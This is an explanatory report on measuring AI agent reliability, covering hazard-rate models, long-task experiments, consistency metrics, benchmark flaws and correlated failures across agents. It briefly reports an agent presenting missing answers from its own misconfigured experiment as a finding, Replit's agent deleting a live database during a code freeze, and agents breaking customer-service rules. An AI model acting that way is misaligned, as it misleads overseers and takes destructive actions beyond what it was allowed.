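METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. Even if that is right, it is uncertain how long the 99% horizon would lag behind the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length 22 months after the 50% horizon if the hazard rate is constant, and 40 months after it on the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

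For a reliability target, the company should test agents on tasks of the length it cares about. A 50% horizon is useful for comparing models and tracking progress, but it can't replace a measured success rate near the limit.

### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

Zhao argues that Hamilton's and Ord's curves don't show that hazard rates decline during a task. A success curve combines many tasks, and some are harder than others of the same length.

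Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. The agent succeeds on 74.5% of one-hour tasks, 61.5% of two-hour tasks and 54.8% of three-hour tasks. Someone who treats these as stages of one typical task will calculate a failure rate of 25.5% in the first hour, 17.4% in the second and 11% in the third. The rate appears to fall only because a smaller share of the surviving tasks are hard.

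Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves a stronger version, in which every task has its own difficulty and Weibull curve, all with the same exponent *w*. A logistic curve with slope β can then come from any exponent *w* of at least β. For a slope of 0.6, the hazard rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which, because all three cases produce the same curve.

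Repeated runs of each task can help. With a constant hazard rate, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. The chance that both short runs succeed should therefore equal the chance that the long run does. If the hazard rate rises, the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first, so the two short runs are the safer choice. In Zhao's model the general rule is

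pass² at length *t* = pass rate at length 2^(1/*w*) × *t*.

If *w* = 2, the hazard rate rises during a run, and the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that a single 1.4-hour run succeeds. If *w* = 0.5, the hazard rate falls, and the equivalent single run lasts four hours.

Zhao applied this rule to METR's public data and found no evidence of falling hazard rates. Several of the leading models seemed to have rising rates. In the older data, all five models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes showed this pattern. In the newer data, nine of ten showed it in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The evidence for rising hazard rates is therefore fairly weak.

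It also depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length, which can look like a rising hazard rate. Researchers normally can't detect this from METR's data, because METR gives each task only one length and records only whether the agent finished it. Detecting it requires running the same task at two lengths and checking the agent's work partway through.

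### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao ran four preregistered experiments to compare a model's accuracy on identical steps in short and long tasks. Each task was a chain of simple arithmetic steps. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at every step it multiplied its last result by the next number in one list and added the next number in the other. All the results were single digits. The short version of each task was exactly the first half of the long version. Each experiment used 100 new tasks and ran each version eight times.

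In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 runs when the task continued to 48 steps. There was also a drop in all the later experiments.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
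| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed every time. In the replication with recommended settings, Qwen3-8B had a 1.8% chance of going wrong in steps 19 to 24 when those were the last steps, and a 13.4% chance when 24 more steps followed.

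The longer lists in the prompt seem to be the main cause. To separate the causes, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked only for the first 24 results, and most of the drop remained. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained only about half of the drop, and asking for more results also made a difference. The prompts for Qwen3-8B grew by just 144 tokens, so its drop occurred well below the lengths at which people usually worry about a model losing track of its input.

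These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, and an agent may not see all of its task's material at the start. But the result undermines estimates of reliability on long tasks made by testing an agent on short pieces and multiplying the success rates. If the pieces are harder within a longer task, such estimates will be too high.

### Longer tasks for agents

The evidence from agents that use tools is messier. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. The table gives success rates with the simpler scaffold, for the average of all ten models and for three of them.

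| Human time | All ten models | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 75.8 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 47.5 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 22.2 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1 | 82.8 | 79.8 | 34.3 |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but the best ones lost much less than a constant hazard rate would predict. Even if every short task took the full five minutes, MiniMax M2.5's success rate on them would imply 47% at one hour and 22% at two. It actually succeeded on more than 80% of tasks in both longer groups.

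Khanal and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that reliability falls faster than independent steps would predict. They assume, without measuring it, that a task of 30 minutes to two hours has about four times as many steps as a short one. Qwen3 30B's success rate on short tasks was 75.8%, so the predicted rate on the longer tasks is 0.758⁴, or 33%, and the actual rate was 22%. But if the longer tasks have eight times as many steps, the prediction is 11% and the model did better than predicted, so the conclusion depends on the assumed multiplier.

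Khanal and colleagues have good evidence that human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. They also gave partial credit for completed parts of a task. The average score in software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it barely moved, from 0.74 to 0.71. A company should probably count an agent's steps instead of the hours it saves.

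Some agents also failed earlier in long tasks. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first part of the task in 1% of its short runs and 25% of its longest ones. This fits Zhao's finding that a long task can be harder from the start. However, the long and short tasks here were different, so the first parts of the long tasks may simply have been harder.

### Errors counted step by step

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, controlled the number of steps directly. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of artificial task. In the task with tools, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each point to reveal the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two steps, but with 16 steps the highest success rate was 33%.

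Mittal concludes that success follows the compounding formula, which was the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the task with tools, however, success seems to drop more abruptly. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four steps and 87% of the time with eight. The formula would therefore predict about 76% with 16 steps, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. Testing it only on short chains would not have revealed this drop.

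Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and takes this as evidence of a rising hazard rate. This is weak evidence, because average accuracy would fall even if the hazard rate stayed the same. The hazard rate covers only runs that are still correct, while average accuracy also includes runs that have already gone wrong. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from an error, so the share of those runs grows with every step. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also unreliable. They start from an average accuracy of 61% per step and give a 42% success rate over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

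Some companies shorten the agent's record of earlier steps to save money. In Mittal's tests, this made performance fall faster as the number of steps grew, although it might be expected to help if long inputs cause errors. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the input, which seems to contradict Zhao. But shortening the record also removes information that the agent may need, while Zhao's longer lists only added numbers that the first steps didn't use. Both results make sense if irrelevant text hurts performance and relevant text helps it.

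An agent's history may also contain its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026) tested the effect of this on tasks in which a model kept a running total over many turns. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. Models, including larger ones, made more new errors when the record contained more old ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided the effect. Most current agents use such models, so the effect is probably less of a problem for them.

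### Mistakes that agents repair

Most of these experiments give an agent little chance to recover. A wrong number in a chain of sums makes every later number wrong, and the model gets no sign that it has made a mistake. Mistakes are easier to correct in programming. If an agent misspells a file name, it gets an error message and tries again. If its code is wrong, a test may fail and point to the faulty line.

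The latest horizons are hard to explain unless agents repair many of their errors. Suppose a task that takes a person a week requires 1,000 actions from an agent. To succeed half the time without repairs, the agent could average only one error in about 1,400 actions. Coding agents run into failed tests and error messages far more often than that, so they must be fixing most of their mistakes. None of these studies directly measured the share of errors repaired. That share would be very useful to know because, in the formula with *r*, raising it from 90% to 99% has the same effect as cutting the error rate tenfold.

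Repair works best for errors the agent can notice. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, so an agent can often check its own work in much the same way. Such checks won't reveal that the agent has misunderstood what the user wants, because its work will pass every test it thinks of. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task the model chose poor measures of success. Repair also comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to the wrong person.

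An outside check partway through a task can stop errors from compounding. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. Suppose an agent with a 1% error rate per step works through 100 steps in blocks of ten and redoes any block that fails an outside check. With one retry per block, the agent completes 91% of its tasks correctly, and with two retries 99%. This assumes that the check never makes a mistake, that a failed attempt has no lasting effects, and that the agent doesn't repeat the same error. It also assumes that the checker can recognize a correct intermediate result, which is much easier for a chain of sums than for a legal brief.

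## How reliable are current agents when they are measured?

Most of the experiments on long tasks recorded only whether an agent succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, also measured how much an agent's results vary from run to run, how well it handles small changes, whether its stated confidence predicts its success, and how much harm its mistakes do. Their study, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

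One study took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and split them into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
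| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost and time are between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy remains when data formats and tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompts | How much accuracy remains when someone rewords the instructions |
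| Predictability | Calibration | Whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

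The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. The other set has 26 tasks from τ-bench that simulate an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

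Rabanser and colleagues then made the conditions harder. They had a language model write five new wordings of every task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and tool names. They also asked each agent, after it finished, how confident it was, and used a language model to check whether the agent had broken any rules.

### Consistency and rewording

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

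(2*p* − 1)².

An agent scores 1 on a task if it passes all five runs or fails all five. It scores 0.36 if it passes four and 0.04 if it passes three. The benchmark score is the average across all tasks.

No model did very well on outcome consistency, and the newest models were not reliably better than older ones on both benchmarks. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75%. That range may predate the team's correction of a mistake in how it calculated the metric.

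The agents chose similar types of action in each run but varied the order, so an auditor would find it hard to compare two runs, even if both succeeded. Costs also varied a lot between repeated runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

The robustness score is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when its tools fail scores 0.9. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Scores varied much more when the instructions were reworded. Many models lost accuracy, although the latest ones did modestly better.

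An agent can recover from a broken server but still misread a request when one word is replaced with a synonym. One likely reason is that a broken server returns an error message, so the agent can try again. When the agent misreads a request, it gets no error message and carries on with the wrong task.

### Confidence and broken rules

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. But calibration may not be much use by itself. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which tasks it got wrong.

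Finding those tasks requires discrimination, which has generally improved on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. This matters for any target that counts a handover to a person as a success, because an agent with poor discrimination will hand over the wrong cases.

On τ-bench, the study checked four rules: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and don't let customers persuade the agent to bypass the policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

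The safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of the overall average because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of its tasks has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would *raise* its average from 0.80 to about 0.85. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its tasks would get the same 0.99. So they treat safety as a separate constraint.

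The test is also too small to reliably find rare disasters. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, so a violation that happens once in 1,000 attempts has only a 12% chance of appearing.

### Reliability rose less than accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It rose only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured than GAIA's open-ended research. All three companies had similar results. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but here too reliability improved less than accuracy.

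Part of the gap may come from the consistency formula. Suppose an old model fails a hard task every time and a new one passes it in four runs out of five. Most users would prefer the new model, but its consistency on that task is 0.36 and the old model's is 1. The formula may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

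The weak discrimination on GAIA doesn't depend on this formula, so it is better evidence that some parts of reliability lag behind accuracy. The team also chose its metrics before running the experiments, so it is less likely to have picked them to get this result.

The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and another scaffold might change the results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The agents ran at temperature zero, which may make them look more consistent than they are in use, since the most accurate settings sometimes need more randomness. The study does not consider attackers.

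### Half the airline tasks were flawed

The original τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of them contained errors, such as incorrect answer keys or ambiguous instructions. If correct work had failed on all 24, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 and compared the results with those from the full set.

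Every agent's accuracy went up significantly without the flawed tasks. Predictability and safety also improved for almost all of them, and calibration improved most. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. This makes sense for consistency, because an agent can fail all five runs due to a wrong answer key and still count as perfectly consistent, so repeating the test won't reveal the error.

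### Will reliability follow from capability?

One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that capable enough models will also be reliable. A model that gets everything right is consistent by definition, and it can accurately report 100% confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only near perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Until they get there, an agent that always fails the same tasks is much easier to work with than an equally accurate one that fails different tasks every day.

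In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say they think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need "near perfect" accuracy, meaning 99.9% to 99.999%, before its reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that language-model agents are on track for this, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. If they are right, a straight line through their own data, which they acknowledge reaches 100% reliability in about three years, is far too optimistic.

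The objection has some merit, because agents could not have reached METR's latest time horizons without making fewer mistakes or repairing more of them. But the reply is stronger when the target is strict. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy would be a large gain for most users, but the agent would still fail ten times as often as a target of one failure in 1,000 allows.

### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

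The models in the Princeton study are no longer the newest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including some of the latest, on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, names or picture but test the same skill. The researchers collected six answers to every question and calculated the probability that all 16 answers would be correct if each question in a family were answered four times.

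In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 answers right in only 86% of question families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest share, at 92.4%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across all models, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

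The drop from 97% to 86% doesn't necessarily mean that the models give different answers to the same question. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right in

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of families. Now suppose a model always got the same 3% of questions wrong, each in a different family. It would fail about 16 of the 136 families and pass 88%. The actual average is much closer to this second figure, so the best models probably make many of their mistakes repeatedly on particular questions. Such mistakes are easier to find by testing than random ones, but only if the tester thinks to ask the right question.

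The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. Individual human raters answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three out of four people could solve. The raters answered each question only once, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 right.

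These are also single questions without tools, so the results don't carry over directly to agents.

### Agents at a research organisation

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six leading models on the work of staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and the grading used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and each met 65% of the requirements on average.

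If a person had submitted this work, Hong and colleagues would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task, so the 65% is not a pass rate. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

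The second mistake is more worrying because anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, but a reader would have to check the experiment's setup to discover that its finding was false.

A month later, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of them met the standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

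Epoch's results understate how well agents do across all office work, because Epoch drops tasks that agents have learned to do. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October test after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that job.

### Failures in live use

Some failures have done damage outside tests. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive apologised.

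Air Canada's chatbot told a customer travelling to a family funeral that they could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages.

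Rabanser and colleagues think that measuring calibration would have exposed the Air Canada problem, because the chatbot gave wrong information without any sign of doubt. That is plausible only if the test had included a question about bereavement fares.

Neither case gives a failure rate, because one deleted database in 10,000 sessions would have made the same headline as one in ten million. But a single case can disprove a claim that something will never happen.

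### Measured failures and the SIL bands

The table compares some measured failure rates with the low-demand SIL bands, which limit the probability that a protective function fails dangerously when it is needed. The row on short tasks comes from Khanal and colleagues' tests of openly available models.

| Measurement | Failures | SIL band with the same number |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's staff tasks, best models in October 2026 | About 1 per task | None |
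| *Humanity's First Exam*, five best models, all 16 answers | 0.14 per family | None |
| Tasks of up to five minutes, MiniMax M2.5 | 0.06 per task | SIL 1 |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, five best models, one answer | 0.02 to 0.04 per answer | SIL 1 |
| Accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes work | 0.001 to 0.00001 per task | SIL 3 and SIL 4 |

The best measured rates, 0.02 to 0.06, are therefore 20 to 60 times the top of the range that Rabanser and colleagues consider necessary (0.001), and 2,000 to 6,000 times the bottom (0.00001). The units differ, so none of these models has "reached SIL 1". The SIL bands cover only dangerous failures, while the tests count every wrong answer, most of which are harmless. On the other hand, a real task may need hundreds of correct steps, and a company can't claim a SIL from a failure rate alone.

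The bands for continuous operation fit a busy agent better than those for equipment that acts only on demand, such as a shutdown valve that may wait years to be used. If an agent gives 100 answers an hour and 3% are wrong, it makes three mistakes an hour. SIL 1 allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, so the agent would meet that limit only if fewer than one in 300,000 of its mistakes were dangerous.

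## Why do pass rates on tasks not add up to assurance of the whole system?

A company that wants to know how often its whole system will do serious harm needs more than an average pass rate. It also needs to know which tasks fail, how bad the failures are, and whether several parts fail at once. It must also check how the parts interact, because they can cause harm together even when each one works correctly.

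### One average, many agents

An agent with an 80% pass rate can have a pass^5 as low as 33%, if its chance is the same on every task, or as high as 80%, if it always fails the same tasks. In general, for an average pass rate *m*,

*m*ᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ *m*.

Real agents fail consistently on some tasks and occasionally on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian across more of METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all passed or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

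*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra passed 58% of its runs. If its chance of passing had been 58% on every task, it would have had a 0.002% chance of passing a task 20 times in a row, but the estimate from its actual results was 47%. Most of its successes therefore came from tasks that it almost never failed. Kimi-K3 was much less consistent. It passed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its estimated chance of passing a task 20 times in a row was only 18%.

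A single run can't show whether an agent passes a task every time or only sometimes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the 24 as a success.

When repeated runs of a task mostly agree, test results are harder to generalise to other tasks. Twenty passes on one task are good evidence that the agent will pass it again, but weak evidence that it will pass a different one.

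### Reweighting the same results

Suppose a firm is choosing between two agents to handle its accounts. Some tasks are lookups, such as finding an invoice, and the others are payments. A failed lookup wastes $1 of somebody's time on average, and a wrong payment costs $500. The figures are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on lookups | 99% | 97% |
| Success rate on payments | 90% | 97% |
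| Pass rate on the test (90% lookups, 10% payments) | 98.1% | 97% |
| Pass rate for a payments team (20% lookups, 80% payments) | 91.8% | 97% |
| Cost of failures per 1,000 test tasks | $5,009 | $1,527 |

Agent A performs better than Agent B on the test but much worse in the payments team, although neither agent has changed. Agent B is also the cheaper choice on the test's mix of tasks, because only three of its 30 mistakes per 1,000 tasks are wrong payments, compared with ten of A's 19.

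The pass rates in the table are weighted averages. If a share *p_k* of the tasks falls in category *k*, and the agent fails a share *θ_k* of them, then

overall failure rate = Σ *p_k θ_k*.

The same formula gave GPT-4o its two very different failure rates for users who ask mostly easy or mostly hard questions.

A developer can partly solve this problem by publishing results for each category, so that customers can apply their own weights. But weighting can't make up for a category that the test left out. Rare tasks with severe consequences are easy to leave out, because there are few examples to base tests on and a realistic test may be dangerous to run.

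### Five parts that each work 99% of the time

Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks. Each of its five parts works on 99 of them, and a task succeeds only if all five parts work. If all five parts fail on the same task, 99 tasks succeed. If they fail on five different tasks, only 95 succeed. The system's success rate can therefore be anywhere from 95% to 99%, and the parts' success rates alone don't determine where in that range it falls.

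The same reasoning works for any number of parts. If part *i* fails with probability *e_i*, then

1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e_n*) ≤ probability that all parts work ≤ 1 − (largest *e_i*),

with zero as the lower limit if the sum exceeds 1. Five independent parts would give 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, which is very close to the worst case. An engineer who multiplies the success rates of very reliable parts in a chain is thus unlikely to be far too optimistic, as long as those rates still hold once the parts are connected.

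The bounds are much wider when the parts are unreliable. Four parts that each succeed on 75% of tasks could all succeed on anywhere from none to 75% of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows how to narrow the range by measuring how often smaller groups of parts succeed together. In its experiment, four agents all succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks. The results for single agents and pairs could guarantee a joint success rate of only 25%, but adding the results for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41%. This method is useful when nobody can run all the parts together often enough to measure their joint success rate directly.

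Another approach is to measure the parts in order. The probability that two parts both work is

P(first works) × P(second works, given that the first has worked).

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to combine guarantees from successive safety checks. The rule doesn't assume independence, but the tester has to measure the second part's success rate on the cases that the first part handles correctly, rather than on the second part's own benchmark.

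### Two agents that each fail 5% of the time

Shared failures make a chain more reliable, because they leave more tasks on which every step works, but they make a backup less useful. Suppose a second agent repeats the work of the first, and the system fails only when both are wrong. If each agent fails on 5 tasks out of 100, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from 0%, if they fail on different tasks, to 5%, if they fail on the same ones. If their failures are independent, it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

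Suppose two agents each fail 5% of tasks, and one serves as a backup for the other. If they fail on the same tasks, the pair still fails 5% of the time and the backup adds nothing. If their failures are independent, the pair fails 0.25% of the time, which is 20 times better. The usual case for a backup relies on the 0.25% figure, but the two pass rates don't show which figure is right. Common-cause failures in hardware create the same problem, and engineers use the beta factor to allow for them. It is harder to see why two programs would fail together, because software has no worn parts or shared power cable to inspect.

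The classic test of independence in software is Knight and Leveson's 1980s experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simple missile-defence system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every program.

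Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 of the students' programs on a million inputs and compared the answers with those of a program that had passed several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

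The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. One part of the task was to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by checking the angle at one of them. If the points are in line, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everybody. They don't blame the specification, which earlier researchers had already tried out.

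The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the technique may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The agents wrote 69 programs, and 48 passed the entry test. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, compares the two experiments. The table shows the number of inputs, out of a million, on which at least two programs failed.

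| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs shared fewer failures in total because they failed less often. But in two of the three languages, joint failures were about 70 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, compared with ten times for the students. Ron and colleagues still found that groups of programs were more reliable on average than single ones, but multiplying the programs' failure rates would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

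### Language models share errors

Models from different companies don't give fully independent opinions, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

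Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because unrelated people would also tend to choose the same tempting wrong option. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail together.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents fail on the same task. In their main experiment, one agent passed its work to another on 6,000 tasks, and a program scored both. Both agents used the same small Mistral model. The first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. Instead, both failed on 36.3%, close to the highest figure possible. Both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

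Some of these joint failures could come from the first agent's mistake spreading to the second. But in another setup, where the agents never saw each other's work, two copies of the model still failed together on about 84% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for one of the agents made their failures less correlated, but not independent. Whether the two different models came from the same company made no consistent difference. These agents failed on more than a third of their tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply to stronger agents.

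Voting has the same weakness. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models and found that the majority was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option and often outvoted those that were right.

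In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), three models read pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for each substance. The majority vote failed in one run out of 90. The best model never failed, and the other two failed in about 8% and 33% of their runs. Voting therefore protected the system from its weakest model, which is valuable if nobody knows in advance which model is best. But the software that combines the answers can fail too, and adding agents can't bring the system's failure rate below that of this software.

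Measuring correlations between pairs of models isn't enough either, because they can understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) counted the questions that all 67 of the models it tested got wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those questions. In open-ended mathematics and coding, they were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as the pairwise correlations suggested.

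### Harm when every part works

In the examples so far, something has always failed, but risk assessments also tend to miss some accidents in which every part met its specification. Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the 1980s experiment, has argued for decades that safety engineers pay too much attention to failures of parts. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system, and an accident happens when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

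A well-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software had to switch off the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Investigators thought the sensors had probably registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, causing the software to switch off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors responded to movement as designed, and the software met its requirements.

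The same thing can happen with two agents in a shop, where one issues refunds for broken goods and the other sends replacements. The shop's policy allows a customer only one of these. Each agent follows its instructions and passes all its tests, but some customers get both a refund and a replacement.

It is fair to count the faulty instructions as a failed part, but the tests came from the same instructions, so the pass rate doesn't reveal the fault. Leveson instead begins with the outcomes that people want to prevent. Engineers turn each one into a rule for the whole system, such as "no customer gets both a refund and a replacement". Then they ask how each program, employee and manager could cause the system to break that rule.

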